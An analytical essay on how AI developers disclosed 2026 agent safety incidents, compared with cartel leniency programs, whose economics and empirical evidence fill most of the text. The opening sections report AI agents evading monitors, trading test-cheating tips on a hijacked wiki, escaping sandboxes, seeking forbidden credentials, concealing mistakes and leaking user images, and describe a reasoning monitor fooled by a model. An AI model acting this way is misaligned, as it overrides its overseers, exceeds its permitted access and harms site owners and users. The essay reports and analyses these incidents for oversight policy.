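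On September 4, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki called DseWiki and used it for about two months to trade tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

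The wiki's moderators had been deleting the agents' pages since June. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which suggested the source but did not prove it. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. Reuters, which broke the story, cited unnamed employees who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. On September 5 it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, and argued that the industry had no standard for when to disclose such behavior.

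Of all these incidents, the wiki incident looks most like deliberate silence. The evidence is strong but incomplete, because the visits to the site are circumstantial and the employees are anonymous. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report, so OpenAI may have told a regulator while saying nothing publicly.

Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan had already asked OpenAI, in a letter sent after the Hugging Face breach, whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office called OpenAI's August 31 response insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs. If the employees' account is accurate, people at OpenAI already knew about the wiki when the company sent that response.

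Researchers now knew what to look for, and by September 9 they had traced the agents to 12 other websites, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, Fortune (2026) reported. These outside researchers had no access to OpenAI's systems and relied on publicly visible traces that the agents had left, some of them in a university's web statistics.

OpenAI then voluntarily disclosed six further incidents on September 16, in which models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not supposed to have, uploaded files to public sites or passed messages between training environments. The earliest dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to publish cases that were ready for disclosure within six business days and those that needed a minor investigation within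 12, with more time for complex cases involving third parties. The Hugging Face and wiki cases both involved third parties, so the new deadlines might not have sped up either disclosure.

Within days, OpenAI and outsiders reported more cases, including 53 images from ChatGPT users that agents had leaked online and a breach of an Australian government website. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), the Axios report behind the figure of tens of thousands of episodes, cited unnamed sources who said the total could still grow. That figure combines successful and failed attempts, and it counts both real-world episodes and tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused any harm.

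Large totals can also come from low rates. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and Mills's sources said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The total therefore suggests that the published cases are a small selection, but it is not a count of hidden breaches.

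By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*). Around the same time, it dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling confidential information, which they dispute (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

### Did one disclosure cause the next?

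The table sets out the main disclosures about agents by what came just before each one.

| Public account | Who found the problem | What came just before | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The victim's announcement | 1 day after making the connection; about 8 weeks after the first sightings |
| Anthropic on three intrusions, July 30 | Anthropic | OpenAI's statement | 6 days after discovery; at least 3 months after the earliest intrusion |
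| Meta on one breach, summer | Not public | A news report | Not public |
| OpenAI on the wiki, September 5 | The wiki's moderators; OpenAI staff, by their own account | The researchers' report and Reuters' story | Weeks after staff knew, by their account |
| OpenAI on six incidents, September 16 | OpenAI | Criticism over the wiki | Up to about 11 months after the event |
| Google on three intrusions, September 19 | Not public | Other developers' disclosures | Not public |
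| Anthropic on a fourth intrusion | Anthropic | Preparation for METR's review | At least 7 months after the event |

Anthropic said that a competitor's disclosure prompted the search behind its July report. There is no good evidence that a competitor's disclosure caused any of the others. OpenAI's statements on Hugging Face and the wiki followed so closely on what outsiders had published that the outsiders' influence is hard to doubt. For Google, the order of events is almost the only evidence. It may have searched because Anthropic urged everyone to, but a contractor's warning or reporters' questions could also have prompted it.

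There may also be a common cause. By 2026 several developers had models persistent and skilled enough to get out of a badly sealed test. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those capabilities could explain why similar incidents clustered in the same months, even if no company was paying attention to another. They explain less well why companies that had published nothing about such incidents all disclosed them between July and September.

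The sample is also biased, because outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that followed Anthropic's advice, found an intrusion and kept quiet from one that never searched. The visible cases can show that disclosures sometimes spread, but not how often they fail to.

Much of the earlier silence was due to ignorance. Anthropic did not know about the open connection, and neither company seems to have known that its graders were reading chains of thought. At OpenAI before July, some staff had seen the warning signs but did not understand them or did not get word to the people in charge. But in the case of the wiki, OpenAI knew enough to speak up and chose not to, if the employees' account is right.

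The cost of searching varies widely. Anthropic's first review produced its findings in a day, while Cross said OpenAI's investigation, which covered 50 petabytes of data, cost $500,000 a day. At that rate, two months of searching would cost about $30 million, and an expense that large gives developers another reason not to search.

Future searches may also find less, because investigators rely heavily on what models write in their chains of thought. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable". Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised this point six days later in a letter about the rogue agents. If models' written reasoning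 becomes a poorer guide to what they are doing, developers will have less to disclose, even if they are honest about what they find.

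## How cartel leniency creates a race to confess

The AI developers that disclosed failures in 2026 gained little by speaking before their rivals, whereas a cartel member that confesses first can avoid its whole fine. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices, but MAN paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues estimate that it avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco also cooperated, but their fines were only reduced.

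In the US, leniency covers only price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets, according to the Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* page. The EU's definition of a secret cartel is wider. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022) mention a car emissions case in which firms coordinated to limit competition on technical development. But both programs require competitors to have coordinated, so neither would cover firms that independently kept the same secret.

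### From a suspicion to a final letter

Suppose a company's lawyers find emails in which its sales managers agree on prices with a competitor. In the US, they would first ask the Antitrust Division, the part of the Justice Department that prosecutes cartels, for a marker, which holds the company's place in line. The rules are in *7-3.000*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors. To get a marker, the company only has to give its name, report that it has found some evidence of a criminal violation, describe the conduct in general terms, and identify the product closely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available. While the company holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy. In September 2026 Daniel Glad, the Division's acting head of criminal enforcement, urged companies to ask for a marker before finishing their internal investigation,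 according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

The European Commission can refuse a marker but routinely grants one, usually for a month, and may extend it if the company shows progress. A lawyer can first ask whether immunity is available, naming the product but not the client, but must promise that the client will apply immediately if it is. Without that promise, a firm could keep calling to find out whether a rival had confessed, and put off its own confession as long as none had.

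The company then has to provide evidence. In the EU, full immunity goes to the first company whose information lets the Commission conduct a targeted inspection or prove the infringement. In the US, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter once the company supplies enough information, and normally sends the final letter only after the investigation and any prosecutions are over. The applicant therefore has to keep cooperating long after it confesses.

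A company seeking leniency must also stop colluding. EU applicants have to leave the cartel right after applying, unless the Commission lets them pretend to still take part until inspectors arrive, for example by taking a rival's calls. They may not destroy evidence or reveal that they have applied. As of 2022, the Commission had withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from the tobacco processor Deltafina, which told the other cartel members about its application before the inspections. The current US conditions do not explicitly require the company to stop colluding, but they do require it to use its best efforts to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance program. The confession must also come from the company itself, not just from a few of its executives.

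The two systems treat later companies very differently. In the EU, the first company after the immunity winner can get 30–50% off its fine, the second 20–30%, and any others up to 20%, if their evidence adds significantly to what the Commission already has. Their order depends on when each first supplies such evidence, which may not match the order in which they applied. If the immunity applicant is disqualified, no other company takes its place.

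Under the US leniency policy, only the first company to qualify receives leniency. A company that reports itself but fails the conditions is not eligible for a declination, meaning a decision not to prosecute, and can only negotiate how its case ends. "Type A" leniency is for a company that reports before the Justice Department's Antitrust Division has opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. A company that reports later can still get "Type B" leniency if it is the first to qualify, the Division does not yet have enough evidence to convict it, and the Division decides that leniency would not be unfair to others.

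Employees may have the most to fear. In an Oklahoma bid-rigging case that ended in convictions in August 2026, the company faced a fine of up to $100 million, and two of its employees faced up to ten years in prison. Under Type A leniency, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division does not charge current directors, officers and employees who cooperate. Under Type B, it decides whether to protect them, so executives have a personal reason to want their company to confess early. A person can also apply alone if the Division has not begun an investigation or heard about the conduct from another source. EU competition law doesn't penalize individuals. Some member states do, but they must protect an immunity applicant's employees if those employees cooperate.

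The US denies leniency to a company that coerced others into the cartel or was clearly its leader or originator. The EU denies immunity only to companies that used coercion, and even these can seek a reduced fine, according to a paper for the OECD. The European Commission has never rejected an immunity applicant for coercion. Excluding ringleaders seems fair, but it gives the other members less reason to fear that the ringleader will confess, because they know it can't get leniency.

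Under a US policy known as Leniency Plus, or Amnesty Plus, a company that was too late to get leniency for one cartel can still get it for a second, separate cartel by being the first to report it. The company also gets a lower fine for the original cartel. Under "Penalty Plus", a company that failed to report a second cartel faces a harsher punishment. Together, these policies give a company already implicated in one cartel more reason than ordinary leniency does to search the rest of its business for others. The Commission's FAQs describe no equivalent. The closest thing they describe is partial immunity within a single case. If a late applicant proves that the cartel lasted longer than the Commission knew, the Commission ignores the extra period when it sets that company's fine.

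### When confession pays

Even with full leniency, a company has to pay lawyers and compensate victims, may lose customers, and gives up the cartel's profits. D is the total of these costs.

Compensation can make up a large part of D. EU law limits it for the immunity winner, which normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers, while victims can demand full compensation from any other cartel member. The UK's competition authority has proposed freeing the first applicant from private damages claims altogether. The European Commission's cartel chief firmly opposed this, according to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026), so the first to confess in the EU must still expect lawsuits.

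The choice to confess also depends on the fine F, the chance p of being caught if nobody confesses, and the chance q of being caught once another firm has confessed. With full leniency, a firm that confesses pays D. A silent firm expects to pay pF if the others are silent too, and qF if one of them confesses.

In a cartel, q is usually much higher than p because the members hold evidence against one another. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* traces this evidence to the members' need to coordinate and check on one another, which a lone offender doesn't have.

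If D is less than pF, a firm should confess whatever it expects the others to do. If D is more than qF, it should keep quiet even if a rival is certain to confess. If D is between pF and qF, its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

The table shows what a firm expects to pay when F = 100, D = 20, p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, with money in millions of dollars.

| | Rival stays silent | Rival confesses |
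|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | 10 | 60 |
| Firm confesses | 20 | 20 |

If each firm expects the other to stay silent, both stay silent, and each expects to pay 10. If each expects the other to confess, both rush to confess to the authority. Both outcomes are stable because neither firm can do better by changing only its own decision.

Now let r be the chance, in the firm's own estimate, that a rival confesses. Silence then costs 10(1 − r) + 60r, or 10 + 50r, and confession costs 20. Confession is cheaper once r exceeds 0.2. For other values, the threshold is

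r = (D − pF) / ((q − p)F)

Without leniency, a firm that confessed would also pay the fine, for a total of 120. It would never confess, even if it knew a rival was about to.

Even with leniency, both firms are better off if both stay silent, since each then pays 10 instead of 20, but leniency makes silence depend on trust. The European Commission's *Leniency* page acknowledges that the program can create "distrust and suspicion among cartel members". That trust is harder to keep in a larger cartel. In a cartel of six, each firm has five rivals, and if they decide independently, a 4.4% chance that each will confess is enough to bring r to 0.2.

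These figures assume, for simplicity, that a firm which decides to confess does so before its rival. Confession is less attractive if two firms race and each has an even chance of winning. Suppose the loser learns that immunity has been taken and stays silent, so that it expects to pay 60. A firm that tries to confess then expects to pay 20 if its rival stays silent and 40 if its rival also tries, or 20 + 20r overall. The threshold rises from 0.2 to one third. Leniency can still start a race, but a firm needs a stronger suspicion that its rival will confess.

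The size of q matters even more. If one firm's confession raised the other's chance of being caught only from 10% to 15%, a silent firm would expect to pay at most 15. With D at 20, neither would confess, however little they trusted each other. AI developers could easily be in this position if each has evidence only about itself.

### What the US changed in 1993 and 2022

The US began its leniency program in 1978, according to an older set of Department of Justice FAQs. At first, prosecutors had discretion over whether to grant leniency, and a company could get it only before an investigation began. The department's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, issued in August 1993, promised that a company that met the conditions "will be granted" leniency, and it let the first company to qualify get leniency even after an investigation had started.

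In the example, a firm has more reason to confess when relief is more certain. With only an even chance of relief, a confessing firm expects to pay half the fine plus D, a total of 70. Staying silent costs it an expected 60 if a rival is sure to confess, so even then it should stay silent. With a 90% chance of relief, confessing costs 30 and is worthwhile once r exceeds 0.4. The threshold falls to 0.2 only if relief is certain.

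The second change kept leniency available after an investigation had begun, when firms were most likely to want it. Under the earlier program, it would have been too late to confess. If an investigation raises the chance of being caught even if no firm confesses from 10% to 30%, the expected cost of silence is at least 30, so a firm should confess even if it trusts its rivals completely.

The 1993 policy kept some pressure on companies to confess quickly. After an investigation began, the Division still had to find that leniency would be fair to others, and this condition became harder to meet as the Division got closer to having enough evidence for a conviction.

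A company could still delay on purpose. The 1993 policy required it to act promptly to end its part in the cartel once it discovered the violation, but not to report the violation promptly. It could stop colluding, keep the evidence to itself and confess only if an investigation or a nervous rival made silence too risky. In April 2022 the Division closed this gap by requiring companies to report promptly after discovering the violation. Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter warned in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* that "sitting on their hands" would have real consequences for companies.

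The rule should make companies that have just found a cartel report it sooner, but it could deter those that have already waited. The policy's text sets no deadline, so a company that has deliberated for months may fear that it no longer qualifies. If it is right, confessing would cost it 120 instead of 20, and it would do better to keep quiet. The rule therefore works best if companies are confident that a few weeks of checking won't disqualify them. Glad's advice to seek a marker early helps them avoid the problem.

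Companies used to race mainly against rival companies to confess, but now they also have to race against insiders, as Glad told cartel lawyers in March in *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote* (2026). Since July 2025 the Division has offered rewards to individuals who report cartels, and a tip from any source can rule out Type A leniency. In the example, r could then include the chance that any employee of either firm goes to the Division. Even two firms that trust each other completely might have to put r above 0.2.

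### How generous leniency should be

The example so far assumes that a cartel already exists, but leniency also affects whether firms form one. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, showed that reduced fines make enforcement more effective but can also encourage collusion by lowering its expected cost.

Suppose an authority investigates 30% of cartels and convicts half of those it investigates. With a fine of 100, a member expects to pay 15. Now suppose the authority cuts the fine to 40 for any firm under investigation that confesses. All of them confess, since they would otherwise expect to pay at least 50. Every investigation then ends in a conviction, but the expected fine falls to 12, which makes joining a cartel cheaper. If confessions save the authority enough work to investigate 40% of cartels, the expected fine rises to 16 and the policy deters cartels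 more than before. Motta and Polo found that the benefit to enforcement outweighs the encouragement to collude if the authority designs the policy optimally.

By the European Commission's count, leniency saved companies about €16 billion in EU fines between 2006 and 2022, €10 billion of it through full immunity. The Commission imposed €15 billion in fines over the same period. Without leniency, it might never have found many of these cartels, so the figures don't show that leniency halved the penalties for collusion.

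Giving relief only to the first firm to confess limits how much leniency reduces fines, and it gives each firm a reason to hurry. Suppose all five members of a cartel rush to confess, and each faces a fine of 100. Full relief for all would leave no fines, while relief for the first alone leaves four fines of 100, an average of 80 per firm. The economist Joseph Harrington favored this rule in his 2008 study of how leniency affects the stability of collusion.

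Offering later confessors smaller discounts can also start a race, as long as each place in line is worth more than the next, and their confessions can supply evidence that the first one lacked. The EU's system follows this logic. In the example, though, a generous discount for the second confessor would reduce the penalty for losing the race, and so weaken the fear that drives it.

Authorities could also pay the first firm that confesses. Spagnolo calls this "courageous" leniency in *Divide et Impera* (2004). The first firm to report receives the fines the others pay, which in theory deters cartels completely and at no cost. In a three-firm cartel with fines of 100, the first to confess would collect 200 and, after paying D, end up 180 ahead. No firm could trust partners who had that much to gain by betraying it, so the cartel would never form and the authorities would never have to pay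 a reward.

In the earlier example, a much smaller reward would be enough to get an existing cartel to confess. Silence costs a firm 10 if everyone else is silent, and confession costs 20, so with any reward above 10 the firm does better to confess whatever it believes about its rivals, and general silence is no longer stable.

Rewards might lead firms to collude, confess and share the proceeds. Under Spagnolo's scheme, the three firms as a group would lose nothing in fines, since the reward equals what the other two pay. The scheme relies on the confessing firm keeping the money, which seems fairly likely if it has betrayed the others but less likely if they planned the confession together.

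Existing leniency programs for firms only reduce or cancel penalties, which Spagnolo calls "moderate" leniency. They can still deter cartels by making collusion riskier. *Divide et Impera* uses a measure of risk from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a simple case like the table above, it amounts to checking which choice is better for a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to confess or stay silent. Silence then costs 35 and confession 20, so silence is the riskier choice, even though both firms would prefer that neither confess. If D were above 35, confession would be riskier. Reducing D can therefore make silence the riskier choice even if D never falls below pF.

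Leniency can sometimes strengthen a cartel, because members can discipline one another by threatening to confess. In the example, confessing costs a firm 10 more than staying silent but raises its rival's expected fine by 50, so a rival tempted to undercut the agreed price has to take the threat seriously.

Cécile Aubert, Patrick Rey and William Kovacic (2006) argued that rewarding employees for reporting a cartel makes collusion more expensive, because the firm has to pay them to keep quiet. The cost grows with the number of employees who know. If ten employees could each earn 5 by reporting, their silence might cost the firm 50, five times what it expects to pay in fines while the cartel holds. An employee's reward only has to make up for one person's risks, such as losing a job or a career, while a firm's reward has to outweigh what the whole company loses by confessing. A cartel can respond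 by letting fewer people know, but each firm still needs someone to deal with the others.

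## What the evidence says about cartel leniency

Competition authorities can count only the cartels they catch. Most of the published estimates collected in Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* suggest that authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels. If an authority's caseload doubles after it introduces leniency, it may be catching a larger share of cartels, or firms may be forming more of them. If the caseload shrinks, firms may have stopped confessing, or there may be fewer cartels.

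The timing of discoveries partly solves this problem. Suppose 200 cartels are active and an authority discovers 10% of them, or 20, in a typical year. Leniency doubles the rate to 20%, so the authority discovers 40 the next year. If discoveries later drop back to 20 a year while the rate stays at 20%, only 100 cartels can still be active. The jump suggests better detection, and the later drop suggests that fewer firms are colluding.

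Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used this kind of reasoning to judge the US leniency reform of 1993, drawing on criminal charges brought in US cartel cases. According to *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2022), Miller modeled the timing of 207 cartel discoveries between 1985 and 2005, allowing for economic growth, fines and the Justice Department's budget. Discoveries peaked after the reform and then fell back to their earlier level. Miller concluded that this pattern was consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

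That conclusion depends on the detection rate staying high. In the example, discoveries would also go from 20 to 40 and back to about 20 if the reform had prompted a single rush of confessions and the detection rate had then fallen back to 10%, with most of the cartels still active. The effect of one reform in one country is also hard to separate from everything else that changed in the mid-1990s. Miller acknowledged that comparing countries that adopted leniency at different times could give a firmer answer.

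### Comparing countries

Dong, Massa and Zaldokas (2019) made such a comparison in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*. Countries introduced leniency in different years between 1990 and 2012, so the researchers could compare firms in countries that had just adopted a program with firms in countries without one. They measured gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production. A successful cartel raises its members' margins even if nobody discovers it, so using margins avoids part of the counting problem.

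Margins fell after countries adopted leniency. An earlier version of the study, *Busted! Now What?* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2014), also found that convictions rose. If more collusion had caused the extra convictions, margins should have risen too. Together, the two results are probably the best evidence that leniency made collusion less profitable.

Firms also got around leniency programs by merging more often with competitors, since a merged company can set one price without conspiring with anyone. In *How Effective Were Leniency Programs Globally?*, Žaldokas reports that these mergers lowered the share prices of the firms' customers, and suggests that leniency may work well only alongside strict merger review.

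Buying part of a competitor may serve the same purpose. In *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions*, Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2022) studied 63 countries and found that firms bought many more minority stakes in domestic competitors as soon as leniency was introduced, but only where the program was considered effective. Purchases of stakes in foreign firms, or in firms that weren't competitors, did not change. A general boom in share buying would not produce this pattern. A firm that owns part of a competitor shares in its losses, so it has less reason to undercut that competitor and presumably less reason to report it.

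Borrell and colleagues compared how long cartels lasted in the EU, which introduced leniency in 1996, and in Spain, which introduced a similar program in 2008. Average duration roughly doubled among cartels that formed before leniency and ended after it, and roughly halved among those that formed after leniency began.

Theory predicts this doubling if leniency is working. Suppose half of all cartels would last 4 years and half 12, for an average of 8. If leniency makes the fragile ones dissolve at once, only the durable ones are left to be discovered, and the average rises to 12 even though fewer cartels exist. Durations fall later, as leniency starts to shorten the lives of new cartels. Studies of Korea found a similar short-run increase, but their long-run results differ. One found a clear fall in duration, and another found a smaller and mixed effect. As Borrell and colleagues admit, none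 of this shows whether undiscovered cartels have become more stable.

Other results are weaker. In 2009 the economist Steffen Brenner examined 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. After the 1996 program began, fines rose and investigations shortened by about a year and a half, but the number and duration of discovered cartels did not change as they would be expected to if the program were deterring cartels. Borrell and colleagues, by contrast, found weak evidence that investigations got longer. Brenner may have missed a deterrent effect because his data covered little of the period after 2002, when the Commission made full immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation.

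### Who confesses, and when

Cartel members in Europe do not usually seem to have raced one another to confess. If they had, most applications would have come before an investigation and close together. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, counted 338 leniency applications in European Commission decisions between 1996 and 2014 and found that 54% came after the Commission had opened an investigation. Successive applications in the same cartel were about 32 weeks apart on average, with a median of about 16. For the US, Zhou cites an estimate that 80–90% of applications came after an investigation had begun.

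In earlier work with Dennis Gärtner, Zhou found that firms often apply for leniency long after their cartel has collapsed. A late confession can help an authority punish the cartel and compensate its victims, and it may deter others, but it comes too late to stop the harm. The finding also suggests that much of what authorities learn through leniency concerns past conduct. That would be a serious limitation for a scheme meant to expose unsafe practices while companies still follow them.

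Zhou also reports a more encouraging change. Before the 2002 reform, the Commission had received a leniency application before it began investigating in only 24% of the cartels it detected. That share nearly tripled after the reform. Firms apparently come forward more often when relief becomes certain, as the earlier arithmetic on confession implies.

The other result is that after the Commission raided one cartel, firms became more likely to confess to separate cartels that shared a member with it. Members of the raided cartel did not become more likely to confess to that cartel. In the overlapping cartels, 44% of the 176 leniency applications with known dates came within six months of a raid in another market. A raid may make companies search their files, or make them expect a partner to confess. Either way, the Commission learned about conduct it wasn't investigating. Anthropic's search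 of its own logs after OpenAI's July disclosure was a similar reaction, though nobody had offered it leniency.

### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the counting problem because the researcher can see every cartel. Participants, usually students, play firms in a market and earn money according to their firm's profits. The researcher randomly assigns them to different rules and watches who colludes.

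*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008; journal version 2012) compared the effects of fines, leniency and rewards for whistleblowers in an experiment. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed. Players reported their cartels to punish partners with fines, even though reporting cost them money too. Leniency deterred more cartels, but those that survived were more stable. Borrell and colleagues list two other experiments that also found higher prices in cartels that formed under leniency.

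It is hard to tell how much of this is selection. If leniency deters the players who trust each other least, the remaining cartels will be sturdier on average even if their members behave no differently, and leniency will have done no damage. But players may also use the threat of confession to stop their partners from breaking the agreement, in which case leniency has made some cartels worse for customers.

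In a 2015 experiment, the same team found that leniency could deter cartels even when the authority had no chance of discovering one by itself. In the previous section's example, a firm faced a fine of 100, a disclosure cost of 20, and a 60% chance of being caught if its rival confessed. If the authority never discovers cartels by itself, a silent firm's expected fine is zero if its rival stays silent and 60 if its rival confesses. Confessing then costs less than silence if the firm thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of confessing. That threshold is one in five when the authority catches 10% of silent cartels. Distrust can therefore substitute for inspection to some degree, but only if each firm's confession makes the others more likely to be caught.

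Subhasish Chowdhury and Frederik Wandschneider also found in 2018 that leniency worked better with a high fine and a low chance of detection than with a low fine and a high chance of detection. In the running example, a fine of 20 with a 50% chance of detection has the same expected cost, 10, as a fine of 100 with a 10% chance. But if the fine is 20, even certain exposure costs a silent firm no more than confessing does, so the firm has no reason to hurry to confess, whatever its rival does. An authority that inspects often but can impose only small fines would get little from leniency.

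Experimenters have also found conditions in which leniency does less. Jeong Yeol Kim and Charles Noussair varied the size of the fine and the number of firms that could receive leniency. Leniency exposed more cartels, but players formed just as many. Offering immunity to more than one firm did not reduce cartel formation either, which modestly supports the first-in rule. Jeroen Hinloopen and Sander Onderstal found experimentally that leniency had no useful effect in standard auctions.

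Two research groups found in 2021 that leniency was less effective in experiments when players could write freely to each other than when the rules restricted their messages. Real executives can talk freely and may have known each other for years, so the restricted experiments could overstate how easily leniency destroys trust. But students in experiments risk a few dollars, while real executives may risk prison. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

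### Fewer applications, and the question of damages

Leniency applications to the European Commission had dropped noticeably by 2021, when Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* described the program as in "a state of hibernation". The number of cartels the Commission convicted had also been falling gradually. Deterrence could explain part of the decline, since many countries see cases surge after they introduce leniency and then slowly fall. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner at the time, did not believe that cartels had nearly disappeared.

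A common explanation is that confession has become more expensive because victims can sue, but their claims also raise the cost of being caught without having confessed. Suppose claims would cost any exposed firm another 30 in the running example. The last column shows how likely a firm must think its rival is to confess before confession becomes the cheaper choice.

| | Cost of confessing | Cost of silence if the rival is silent | Cost of silence if the rival confesses | Threshold |
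|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damages claims | 20 | 10 | 60 | 20% |
| Claims of 30 against any exposed firm | 50 | 13 | 78 | 57% |
| Claims of 30, but the first to confess is exempt | 20 | 13 | 78 | 11% |

Damages claims discourage cartel members from confessing if the confessor has to pay, and encourage confession if only the other members do. In an experiment by Olivia Bodnar and colleagues (2023), private damages led players to form fewer cartels but made the surviving cartels more stable. The added stability disappeared when the rules protected the whistleblower from paying.

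Lawmakers have tried weaker versions of this protection. EU law limits which victims can collect from an immunity winner and keeps leniency applications from claimants, but Wolters Kluwer considers these advantages very limited. The UK proposal to exempt the first confessor from damages altogether would protect it most, at some cost to victims. Theoretical work by Paolo Buccirossi and colleagues (2020) suggests combining minimal liability for the whistleblower with full access for claimants to the authority's evidence. Claimants could then recover more easily from the other cartel members, who would have more to fear. The EU rule, by contrast, protects the applicant partly by withholding some of that evidence.

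Damages may not be the only cause. Catarina Marvão and Giancarlo Spagnolo blame "leniency inflation", in which so many members of a cartel qualify for discounts that none has much reason to confess quickly. Marvão has also found that repeat offenders received larger fine reductions, possibly because they had learned how to use the system.

An authority can weaken its own program as well. *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Harrington and Chang, 2015) showed that leniency can plausibly lead to more cartels. This could happen, for example, if staff spend their time on cases that firms bring to them and stop looking for others. A cartel whose members trust each other then becomes safer. If fines are low, the extra confessions may not make up for the lost investigations.

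### An agreement not to clean better

In July 2021 the European Commission for the first time punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Their diesel cars used selective catalytic reduction, which removes harmful nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution carried in a separate tank. In some driving conditions, injecting more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Drivers regard refilling as an unnecessary cost, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo, and a bigger tank adds weight and takes up space.

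The carmakers discussed the technology at regular meetings known as the "circles of five". According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), its official summary in Polish, they agreed on June 25, 2009 to use small tanks, of about 8 to 10 liters for most manufacturers. The tanks would last 10,000 kilometers, assuming a car used no more than a liter per 1,000 kilometers. The carmakers knew that using more could clean the exhaust beyond the legal standard in some conditions, and they signaled to one another that they would not aim for that.

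They also shared details of their tank sizes, refill ranges and expected AdBlue consumption. A company that knows its competitors' plans doesn't have to worry that one of them will advertise a cleaner car. The conduct lasted until October 1, 2014, when they confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank size.

Daimler applied for immunity on December 9, 2015, more than a year later. That September, Volkswagen had admitted to installing software in 11 million cars to reduce emissions during official tests (Daily Sabah, 2017). With regulators now examining diesel engines, Daimler may have decided that the old meetings would come out anyway. It had also learned that confessing late was expensive. Inspectors had raided the truck makers in 2011 after MAN confessed, and Daimler eventually paid about €1.01 billion in that case, even after a 30% leniency discount (European Commission,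 2016).

Volkswagen applied for leniency on July 4, 2016. Torque News' *Daimler Beats VW, BMW As Key Whistleblower in Europe Car-Cartel Probe*, which relied on German press reports, reports that Volkswagen applied ten days after a raid in an unrelated inquiry into steel purchasing and believed it was the first to confess. That timing would fit Zhou's finding about raids in other markets. The article adds that minutes of the exhaust working group had recorded complaints about Daimler's poor attendance. Volkswagen might have taken this as a warning.

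Daimler paid nothing and avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to the Commission announcement reprinted in IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). Volkswagen paid about €502 million after a 45% leniency reduction, and BMW, which never applied for leniency, paid about €373 million. These fines already included a 10% discount for settling and a 20% discount because the Commission had not brought such a case before. If confessing had cost Daimler €100 million in legal fees and claims (an invented figure), it would have been worthwhile at any chance of detection above about 14%, even if Daimler fully trusted its competitors to stay silent.

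BMW's decision to fight may have been reasonable. In a statement that Rebstock published as *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW says it considered the original allegations exaggerated and set aside about €1.4 billion for a possible fine. The Commission then dropped most of the allegations, including the one that the companies had jointly developed software to restrict AdBlue dosing, and BMW released about €1 billion of the money. A company that confesses early may end up admitting to charges that the regulator could not have proved.

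BMW also denied that the talks were secret or had affected its cars. It said the talks were meant to persuade the petroleum industry to build a convenient network for refilling AdBlue, and that it had told that industry and the carmakers' trade associations about its aims. The Commission found that the companies had built much larger tanks than those they discussed, and never introduced a uniform size. The agreement may therefore have caused less pollution than the headlines implied. It was still illegal, because EU law prohibits agreements whose purpose is to restrict competition, even if nobody carries them out.

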